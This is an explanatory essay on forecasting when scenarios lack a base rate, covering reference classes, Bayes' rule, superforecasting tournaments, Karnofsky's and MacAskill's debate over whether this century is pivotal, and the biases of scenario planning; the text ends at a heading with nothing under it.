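# Reasoning about futures when every candidate scenario lacks a base rate

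## Base rates, reference classes and where they run out

To estimate the probability of an event, many forecasters begin with the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. If a river has flooded in 30 of the last 100 winters, 30 percent is a sensible first guess for next winter. A forecaster can then raise or lower it for anything unusual about the coming season.

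Some questions have no record of similar cases from which to take a base rate. Nobody has a list of past civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, and there have been too few ten-thousand-year stretches of history to know how they usually turn out. Even the cautious answer, that things will carry on much as before, arguably describes something without precedent. Forecasts on such questions can differ widely. For example, superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, and specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) have given quite different probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. The ordinary method of starting from a base rate is easiest to see in a case where the record existed but the forecasters overlooked it.

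### An ordinary forecast from a base rate

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years.

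Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert in curriculum development, how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same point onward. Fox answered, with some embarrassment, that about 40 percent had never finished, and that those that did had all taken between seven and ten years. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox put it a little below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

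A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. In the story, the reference class is the teams Fox could remember, and the base rate of failure is 40 percent. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), used the episode to distinguish two ways of forecasting. Forecasters taking an inside view start from the case at hand, considering the plan and the obstacles to completing it, imagining how events might unfold and extrapolating current trends. Those taking an outside view start from "the statistics of a class of cases" similar to the present one and estimate where the present case falls among them.

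Forecasters now use "outside view" more loosely than its 1993 definition, under which extending a trend belongs to the inside view. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, warns that people apply the label to trend extrapolation, and even to their own hunches about how common something is. This matters in an argument because "I am taking the outside view" sounds like an appeal to a record of past cases, and sometimes no such record exists.

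Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eventual eight years a fluke, and one textbook could hardly validate a method anyway. His more general argument for the outside view is that past outcomes reflect causes a planner would never think to list. The team's plan made no allowance for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that later delayed the work, because no one could have foreseen those particular events. But other teams had run into troubles of their own, and their completion times already included the delays.

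The base rate is then a starting point for adjustment. Kahneman gives the example of guessing the height of a woman known only to live in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city. Learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team is a reason to raise that guess.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how large such an adjustment should be. It takes two inputs. The prior is the probability a forecaster gives to a scenario before counting the evidence under discussion. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one scenario than under another. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where a 40 percent chance becomes odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3:

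posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior is the forecaster's view once the evidence is in.

The curriculum team shows how the same evidence can lead to very different conclusions when the base rate changes. Fox's record gives prior odds of failure of 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance. Fox also judged the team slightly below average. Suppose, using an invented number, that such a verdict is 1.5 times as common among teams that go on to fail as among teams that finish. Multiplying the prior odds by 1.5 gives even odds, so the chance of failure rises to 50 percent. If only one team in ten had ever failed, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, and the same verdict would raise them to 1 to 6, or about a 14 percent chance of failure.

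People tend to neglect the prior. Beck describes an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, in which participants read personality sketches. One group learned that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another learned the reverse. Participants could correctly say how likely a randomly chosen sketch was to describe an engineer. But they judged a particular sketch by how much it sounded like an engineer, and largely ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

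When a question has no base rate, Bayes' rule still applies, but there is no obvious way to choose the prior. Two people may then agree on every likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities because their priors were far apart.

### How superforecasters start

The evidence that base rates help comes mostly from forecasting tournaments. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a contest in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winning group took its 60 best performers from the first year, about the top 2 percent, and placed them in five teams of twelve for the second. If luck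 had explained the first-year results of these superforecasters, their scores should have fallen back toward the average, but they showed no sign of doing so.

The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up squared errors and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. On forecasts from the first week of a question, superforecasters averaged 0.25, against 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the averages were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. The superforecasters also worked together, so the gap reflects good teamwork as well as individual skill.

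It is harder to say how much of this success comes from base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Of the ten principles in the later versions of the course, using comparison classes (another name for reference classes) was most strongly linked to accuracy. That finding relied on forecasters ticking a box to say which principles they had used.

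Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. In the IARPA tournament data, the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.32, the highest of any text feature they measured. In a separate 2019 tournament, the correlation was 0.18. Both correlations are modest, and the program relies on words such as "year", "last" and "average", so it may partly be detecting a broader habit of consulting data.

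Forecasters in the 2019 tournament had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One reasoned about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known such launch was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues expect the second forecaster to be more accurate over many questions, but they grant that shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison.

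The usual procedure is to find the base rate first, then adjust for the particulars. Steinhardt's *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021) works through the example of estimating, in November 2021, the chance that Joe Biden would still be US president on November 1, 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 (84 percent) had run their full length. Five of the others had ended earlier in the term than Biden had already reached, and excluding them raises the figure to 92 percent. Mortality tables gave a 78-year-old man about an 85 percent chance of surviving the term.

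Steinhardt then split the question by cause. He estimated a 10.5 percent chance of natural death (lowered to account for Biden's wealth), 3.5 percent for assassination, and 2 percent for resignation, removal or the end of the presidency itself. These add up to 16 percent, leaving an 84 percent chance that Biden would stay in office. Biden was still president on that date, but a single outcome cannot show whether 84 or 92 percent was the better estimate. The question is easy because several different reference classes give roughly the same answer.

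### Three ways a base rate can be missing

A historical frequency is weaker evidence than a share of a population. Beck points out that if 5 percent of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5 percent chance of having it. If North Korea had tested an intercontinental missile in 5 percent of the last 50 years, it would not follow that next year's chance is 5 percent, because a government decides on each test for political reasons. The frequency is still a reasonable starting point if the event has happened at least occasionally, forecasters can agree on which cases to count, and the causes of those cases are still present.

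Some events, such as California seceding from the United States, have never happened, so their count is zero. Zero is a bad prior because multiplying it by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence could change the forecast. Steinhardt's rough substitute is to give the event a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) at the next opportunity after *n* opportunities without it. Under this rule, someone who was late to the first two meetings has a 25 percent chance of being on time for the third. Applying the rule to California requires deciding what counts as an opportunity, which could be a year, a presidential election or a constitutional crisis. The estimate also depends on whether the reference class is California alone or all American states, since eleven Southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861.

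In other cases there are plenty of past examples, but the rate depends on which ones the forecaster counts. Beck considers a forecaster early in the COVID-19 pandemic who wants the chance that US inflation will exceed 5 percent in a year. Inflation had exceeded 5 percent in 15 of the previous 73 years, about 20 percent, but in none of the previous 30. The logician John Venn had pointed out by 1876 that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that the more closely a class fits the case, the fewer members it has to count. Forecasters have argued ever since about which class to use.

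The inflation question also had a problem that choosing between 73 years and 30 could not have fixed, because the process that produced the past cases had changed. Almost none of the years in either count contained anything like a global pandemic, and in 2022 US consumer prices rose by about 8 percent. Beck, a professional forecaster, admits he stayed too close to the base rate. His test for leaving it is whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and he advises keeping it when in doubt, since many causes that nobody has listed may not have changed. This is sensible advice, but it is easier to apply in hindsight, because large changes in conditions are fairly common and most of them leave most base rates intact.

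Each of these problems needs a different response. If the event has never happened, the forecaster has to build a prior from something other than a simple count. If the reference classes give conflicting rates, the forecaster needs a reason to prefer one class or a way to combine several. If the process has changed, collecting more old cases only makes the forecaster more certain of a number that no longer applies. Forecasting whether AI will drive humanity extinct involves all three problems. Human extinction has never happened, the candidate classes (extinct species, say, or new technologies) have very different records, and the arrival of highly capable AI might change the process that generated those records.

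### The time horizon

Whether a usable base rate exists also depends on the question's time horizon. "Little will change" is an excellent forecast for next year because most governments, borders and institutions that exist in January still exist in December, and a forecaster can check this against many past years.

The forecast "little changes" becomes less likely to be right as the period grows, even if the world becomes no less stable. Suppose, again with an invented number, that each year carries a 2 percent chance of a change big enough to overturn the present order. The forecast then has a 98 percent chance of being right over one year, 82 percent over ten years, 13 percent over a hundred and almost no chance over ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the 2 percent stays fixed, and over a long enough period that assumption is as uncertain as the forecast.

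The forecast that little will change over ten thousand years has no useful track record. The last ten thousand years began when farming was young and nobody had built a state or a writing system, and ended with nuclear weapons and computers. Change was much slower in earlier periods of that length, but everyone then lived by foraging, which nearly all of humanity has since given up. A forecaster who counts those periods gets a very different rate from one who doesn't, and there are no further cases to show which rate is better.

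The tournament evidence comes from the near end of this range. The questions Mellers and colleagues scored stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Superforecasters have therefore shown skill, and base rates have proved useful, over periods in which the world mostly stays the same.

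## Does a scenario's strangeness count against it?

When a question has no base rate, people often use a cruder test and ask whether the scenario sounds too strange to be true. This works well when a founder expects a new startup to become the next Google. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that the test fails for humanity's long-run future because every account of that future is strange. His essay *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* compares three views on whether humanity will spread through the galaxy.

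### Three views of the galaxy

Karnofsky thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity before 2100. The resulting civilisation could soon send out spacecraft carrying robots to mine other planets and build settlements that last for billions of years. Filling the Milky Way would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast present-day spacecraft, and Karnofsky expects it to take much less. If he is right, people alive today are among the first of a staggering number who will ever live, and our star, out of hundreds of billions, is the one whose inhabitants fill the galaxy. He admits that he was sceptical of this claim for many years because it was so grand.

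A more conservative person might agree that humanity will settle the galaxy but expect it to take far longer. Perhaps AI still needs an enormous number of breakthroughs, and expansion is 500 years off. Or perhaps today's civilisations will crumble, others will rise and fall after them, and the first settlements will come in 100,000 years, ten times as long as civilisation has existed. Karnofsky plots this future and his own on the same timeline of the galaxy, and they differ by less than one pixel. People living now would still be among a tiny early fraction of everyone who ever lives.

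A sceptic thinks humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Space settlement may be impossible, or nobody may want it. Humanity may die out first, although an AI that destroyed humanity might go on to fill the galaxy itself. An alien species may get there before us. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined probability of more than 50 percent. But he finds it wild to treat them as overwhelmingly likely, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over the next 100,000 years.

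His case against the sceptic is weaker than his case against the conservative. The conservative's scenario is itself strange. His objection to the sceptic is that the sceptic is overconfident, which wouldn't apply to a sceptic who allowed a 30 percent chance of settlement. The scenario in which humanity stays near Earth and eventually dies out sounds fairly ordinary, since every other known species has stayed on Earth and nearly all species that ever lived are extinct.

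Karnofsky's answer rests on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they could have arisen around so many stars in our galaxy. Expansion into space looks feasible, yet the galaxy looks empty. He would find our position unremarkable if the galaxy were crowded or space travel looked hopeless. He thinks the best explanation is that intelligent life hardly ever arises, so our species has already taken the least likely steps toward filling a galaxy. That would make our position unusual whatever we do next. But he grants that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because whatever had stopped other species from expanding would probably stop us too.

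### Why steady growth cannot last

The future most people picture is a continuation of the present, with an economy that grows by a few percent a year. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky argues that such growth has to end fairly soon by the standards of human history. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

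The Milky Way contains about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms on a generous estimate, and nobody could get beyond it in 8,200 years without travelling far faster than light. Each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

Some readers objected that growth doesn't have to use more matter, because people could keep making life better through creativity alone. Karnofsky responded in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He had already granted in the original essay that such an economy is imaginable, but only after a transformation far beyond anything in human history. Defending steady growth this way therefore means accepting a very strange future instead of an ordinary one.

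If steady growth ends, Karnofsky sees three main possibilities: stagnation, an explosion of even faster growth that soon reaches its limits, or collapse. The arithmetic doesn't make any of them more likely than the others. *The future of growth*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson to argue that growth rates will fall to near zero. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is less likely than an explosion, because growth has sped up over several thousand years. A curve fitted to that history reaches infinity this century, which he takes to mean the fastest growth that physical limits allow. He acknowledges that people still debate whether the curve has the right shape.

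A scenario is strange only relative to some reference class. On a chart that starts in 1950, growth looks steady, and an explosion would be a bizarre break. On a chart that starts in 5000 BC, the line stays almost flat for most of its length and then turns nearly vertical, so the last two centuries are the anomaly and a return to stagnation would look normal. Fisher and Severini (2025) find the same kind of disagreement in debates over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, will transform society. They argue that the two sides differ mainly over the history and future of technological change, and much less over the technology itself. The choice of reference class is therefore part of the dispute.

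### When the penalties cancel

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests that "too wild" is usually shorthand for a simple reason a claim looks improbable. For example, there may be millions of startups, and hardly any become Google. Colleges have mattered for hundreds of years, so they will probably still matter in ten years. In such cases the feeling of strangeness stands in for a base rate, and a forecaster can lower the scenario's prior to account for it.

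A penalty that falls equally on every scenario has no effect, because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent and only the ratios between them matter. Suppose three strange scenarios are alike except for their penalties, which we'll set at 1/1000, 1/2000 and 1/1000 for illustration. Dividing each penalty by their total gives probabilities of 40, 20 and 40 percent. Making every penalty a million times harsher would give the same probabilities. But if we added an otherwise similar ordinary scenario with no penalty, it would get over 99 percent of the probability.

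| Scenario | Penalty | Probability without an ordinary scenario | Probability with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange A | 1/1000 | 40% | 0.10% |
| Strange B | 1/2000 | 20% | 0.05% |
| Strange C | 1/1000 | 40% | 0.10% |
| Ordinary | none | not on the list | 99.75% |

The combined probability of the three strange scenarios has fallen from 100 percent to about 0.25 percent. Karnofsky's argument therefore works only if no ordinary scenario belongs on the list, and overlooking even one defeats it. The founder who expects to build the next Google cannot use the argument, because "the company stays small or fails" always belongs on the list.

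Schwitzgebel (2014) makes a similar argument in philosophy. *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* defends "crazyism" about the mind, the view that something contrary to common sense must be true of it, but that nothing compels us to believe any particular candidate. Schwitzgebel can rule out the ordinary candidates all at once because he thinks common sense about the mind is probably incoherent, so no fully worked-out theory could agree with all of it. Karnofsky has no such general argument about the future, so he has to address the ordinary candidates one at a time.

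In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel extends the claim to the basic structure of the cosmos and concludes that all the viable theories are bizarre and dubious. Their dubiousness matters to forecasters because showing that the cautious view is strange removes one reason for preferring it but provides no evidence for the dramatic view.

### Unequal strangeness and shorter horizons

The penalties may also be far from equal. Settling the galaxy this century is much less probable than settling it at some point within 100,000 years, though the difference is invisible on a chart covering billions of years. If the launch is equally likely to come in any of the next thousand centuries, the chance that it comes in this one is 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky makes this calculation himself in *Forecasting transformative AI*, and he gets the same figure from a 10 percent chance of a launch within the next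 hundred centuries. Both the conservative view and Karnofsky's are strange because they put us near the start of something enormous, but Karnofsky's is also strange because it picks out our own century.

The decision's time horizon matters too. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky paraphrases a common reaction to his growth argument as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" That reaction is reasonable for many purposes. Suppose steady growth must end within 82 centuries and is equally likely to end in any of them. The chance that it ends in a given century is then about 1.2 percent, and in a given decade about 0.12 percent. Someone planning a ten-year budget can therefore accept all of Karnofsky's growth calculation and still treat "little will change" as the ordinary candidate. They would need some other reason, such as direct evidence about AI, to expect a break so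 soon.

### The prior that this is the most influential time

The extra penalty for picking out our own time could be much harsher than 1 in 1,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit believed that we live at "the hinge of history", a period that will decide the rest of human history. William MacAskill argued against this in a 2019 forum post and then in a revised chapter. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) asks whether people who want to improve the distant future should spend their money now or invest it for later. Money earning 5 percent a year above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good. He therefore defines a time's influence as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of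 the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill sets his prior by treating himself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, which is called the self-sampling assumption. By the same reasoning, the prior chance that a person in Scotland is among the country's 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, his chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is 1 in 100 million. Raising even that to 1 in 10 would take a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. He notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and that a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive". The case for a pivotal century rests on informal arguments, and he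 doubts that they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy", which he distinguishes from merely improbable. Any sequence of 52 shuffled cards is as improbable as any other, but a dealer who turns up the whole pack in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history should suspect their own reasoning, because bad reasoning leads to that conclusion much more often than good reasoning does. Events close at hand seem more important than distant ones, and people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate the risk. He quotes Li Si, who said "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages" when he urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rest of China more than two thousand years ago.

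Karnofsky's cancelling argument does little to answer this suspicion, because the suspicion is about the person arguing, not the scenario. Even if every possible future is strange, people may be more prone to imagine that their own lifetime will decide the course of history than that some century 50,000 years away will.

### Ord's reply and MacAskill's answer

In the comments on MacAskill's original post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the evidence could not overcome a prior that low, but argued that the prior was wrong. Some decisive events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once. Even if the risk of such an event is the same in every century that begins without it having happened, the event is more likely to happen in an earlier century than in a later one. The prior should therefore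 decline over time instead of staying flat until some arbitrary end date.

Ord estimated this with a rule like the 1/(*n* + 2) estimate for events that have never happened. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives the next one a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure a century today contains far more of human history than a century in the Stone Age. The chance is then about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent under a variant of the rule.

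MacAskill replied that the two of them were setting priors on different claims. Ord's concerned whether a decisive event would happen this century, and his own concerned whether he was among the most influential people ever. Applied to the second kind of claim, Ord's rule gives odd results:

- The first human being would have had to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow.
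- If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only three quarters, although one of them must be.
- The answer changes with the starting date, which could be the origin of our species, the first farms or the first computers.

Ord answered that he would not use the rule for qualities like strength, where one person being strong does not stop a later person from being stronger. He also objected that MacAskill's method seemed to make extinction in the next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the risks. But he conceded that his own rule, in its simplest form, gives only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the present without a decisive event. Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow through time, and thought the most influential moment was more likely than not already past, with about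 a 2 percent chance that it would fall in the next ten centuries.

These priors range from far below 1 in 100 million to 1 in 20, and nobody in the exchange had a decisive argument for any of them. MacAskill said he had expected to disagree with his critics about the evidence but found that they disagreed mostly about the prior.

### The later version

In a note to his chapter, MacAskill dismisses Ord's proposal as a red herring. If there are reasons to think early people are especially influential, he wants to treat them as evidence rather than build them into the prior. He grants two such reasons. The first is that humanity still lives on a single planet, where one person can reach almost anyone else at once and a given sum of money is a comparatively large share of the total. The second, which he considers the strongest argument against his position, is that the economy is growing at a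 rate that cannot last. He writes that anyone who thinks it even 10 percent likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually rapid growth should give at least 10 percent to our being among the most influential 10,000 years.

He still doubts that the most influential people are alive now. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could not have known about most threats to humanity's survival. People today can do more good with the same resources because they know more, and he expects their descendants to know even more.

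Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the claim is not Parfit's. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes an enormous future. If we knew that his version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because humanity would be sure to last. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be enormous. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. The self-sampling assumption then gives the prior of being among the million most influential of them as E(1/*N*), the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures. Using 1/E(*N*), which is 1 divided by the average of *N*, would be a mistake.

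The two can be very different. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of the current generation are the last. If they are, *N* is 7,700 and the chance of being among the top million is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by 10 percent gives about 1 in 77,000, before counting any other possible future. That is about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

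Nearly all of this increase comes from futures that are cut short. If humanity fills the galaxy, the self-sampling prior is as low as before. Mogensen's correction therefore helps the case for fearing extinction soon much more than it helps Karnofsky's view that we may be the first of a vast galactic population.

Karnofsky and MacAskill still end up closer than their starting points suggest. MacAskill's 10 percent, spread evenly over a hundred centuries, comes to 1 in 1,000 for each, the same figure that Karnofsky reached. In 2019 MacAskill put his final estimate between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said it felt made-up and unstable. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 percent, and he accepted that evidence about AI had to close a gap of roughly a hundredfold. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 15 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 180. That is a demanding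 standard for informal arguments, but it is tens of thousands of times smaller than the ratio of 10 million that MacAskill's starting prior required.

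## Drawing up the list of scenarios

Karnofsky's argument that every future is strange fails if the list of futures leaves out an ordinary one. A forecaster therefore has to draw up the list carefully before assigning probabilities. Military and corporate planners have written such lists since the 1950s, a practice called scenario planning. They describe several ways the future might go, usually without assigning probabilities to them.

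### From nuclear war to the oil market

Herman Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he had no record to consult. Instead, he wrote out imagined sequences of events leading into such a war to see what choices leaders would face.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how planners at Shell's French arm, where he then worked, tried Kahn's approach around 1970. Two important things about the French market were hard to predict: how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, and whether the government would stop favouring French oil companies. Two possible answers to each question gave a grid of four scenarios.

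Planners now usually draw up scenarios using a grid. They list the driving forces, meaning the trends and decisions that will shape the outcome. They pick the two that matter most and are least predictable, cross them to get four combinations, and write a story for each. Then they choose signposts, which are early events that would suggest which story is coming true.

Wack himself thought the French grid was of little use, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. When his colleagues wrote four scenarios for the whole company, senior managers found nothing in them to act on. He decided that planners should first separate what was uncertain from what earlier events had settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict a flood at Benares about a week later.

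Wack's team then went through the oil-producing countries one by one and asked what each would want. Demand was rising fast, and Saudi Arabia had enough oil to meet much of it. But the Saudi government would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a good reason to leave oil in the ground. The team concluded that a disruption was coming, though they could not say exactly when.

In September 1972 they presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one, oil ran short and prices rose steeply around 1975. In the other, supply somehow kept up with demand, and the planners spelled out what that would require. They called one version the "three miracles":

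- Every major oil region had to yield the reserves that Shell needed from it, although the company's own explorers gave each region only a 30 percent chance.
- The producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted.
- No war or accident could ever interrupt supply, because nobody would have any spare capacity.

Many managers took ample supply for granted. Once the planners had written out what it depended on, it no longer looked like the ordinary scenario. Karnofsky's arithmetic similarly makes steady growth look less ordinary.

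### Does it improve decisions?

The shock came in October 1973, two years earlier than in the scenarios. Shell's preparation for it is the best-known evidence for scenario planning, but it is weak because Wack was describing his own team's success at one company in one crisis, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios. Wack also reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them.

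Later writers on Shell deny that prediction was ever the aim (Harvard Business Review, 2013). *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as coherent and credible stories that help a company prepare for different futures. This makes the method hard to test, because a story without a probability can't be scored against the outcome the way a forecast can.

People often treat unlikely events as impossible, but scenarios can keep those events under consideration. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, give an example of each from national security. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because the plot seemed so unlikely. An exercise that same year, in which officials responded to an imagined smallpox attack, exposed a shortage of spare hospital capacity.

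But planners can also fixate on one dramatic scenario. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping weapons ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely.

The IARPA forecasting tournament provides slightly better evidence, because its organisers scored the results. They trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development, which included identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases. In *Better forecasting*, Collins considers the training a rare example of people learning to overcome their biases. But the scenario group also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent, which planners in Wack's tradition don't do.

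### Why detailed stories seem more likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can only make it less probable, since the original events must still happen and so must the extra one. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman tested for it in July 1982 on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations.

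The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the scenario that required both events more than three times as likely. They also gave 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in US oil consumption, but 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves.

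Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to the causal link between the two events. An invasion would make a diplomatic break quite likely, and people let that impression influence their estimate of the whole story. In another experiment, students read about a Mr. F., chosen at random from a health survey, and 58 percent judged it more probable that he "has had a heart attack and is over 55" than that he "has had a heart attack". When the question paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of a different man, the error rate fell to 29 percent.

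A good scenario writer supplies these causal links. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Relying on a single story also biases estimates towards outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely, such as a careful plan failing.

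### What people forget when it is not on the list

An incomplete list also distorts judgement. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a fault tree, a diagram of possible causes, for a car that fails to start. They estimated what share of failures each branch caused. The full version had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Other students saw a version with three of the branches missing and should have added those branches' shares to "all other problems".

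They moved only a small part of them. The table also shows a later run with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Missing branches | Correct share for "all other" | Share they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

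The "correct" share here is the total that people who saw the full diagram gave to the missing branches and "all other." Most of the missing probability went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26 to 43 percent in the first group of students. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested several explanations and found that the error occurs mainly because people don't think of the missing causes. Uncertainty about which category a cause belongs in can add to the problem.

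Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so the same event seems more likely when it is described in more detail. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this on 59 hospital doctors, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and "none of the above" averaged 50 percent. The other half were given three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" together averaged 69 percent, though they covered the same possibilities that the first group had put at 50.

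In the same paper, 52 expert physicians each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164 percent. When two groups of medical students each judged one of just two outcomes, leaving hospital alive or dying there, the groups' estimates added up to 99 percent. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into parts and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail.

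### When imagining more futures makes forecasts worse

Breaking categories into parts can backfire by inflating probability estimates. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through detailed scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada. Their probabilities added up to 100 percent when the question was simple, but the total averaged 158 percent after they split it into many branches with different election results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. Collins recounts these results from Tetlock's 2005 book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

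Tetlock called his experts foxes if they drew on many different ideas and hedgehogs if they applied one big idea to everything. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercise raised their total probabilities the most, to 209 percent. After the experts adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100 percent, the foxes were about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs. Caplan adds in *Mind Wide Open* that the exercise most affected foxes who specialised in the topic, and that it raised probabilities for events that never happened.

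The final adjustment did not correct the error, as an invented example shows. Suppose an expert starts with an 80 percent chance that Canada stays whole and a 20 percent chance that it breaks up. Imagining many kinds of break-up raises the second estimate to 78 percent but leaves the first unchanged. The total is now 158 percent. Scaling it back to 100 gives 51 and 49 percent, so the expert's estimate of a break-up has more than doubled without any new information about Canada.

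Canada did not break up, so an exercise that favoured dramatic outcomes was bound to look inaccurate on that question. It might have looked better in a country that was about to break up. When every scenario on a list is dramatic, imagining more futures doesn't bias people toward drama, but it still unfairly favours whichever scenario has the most branches.

### The catch-all

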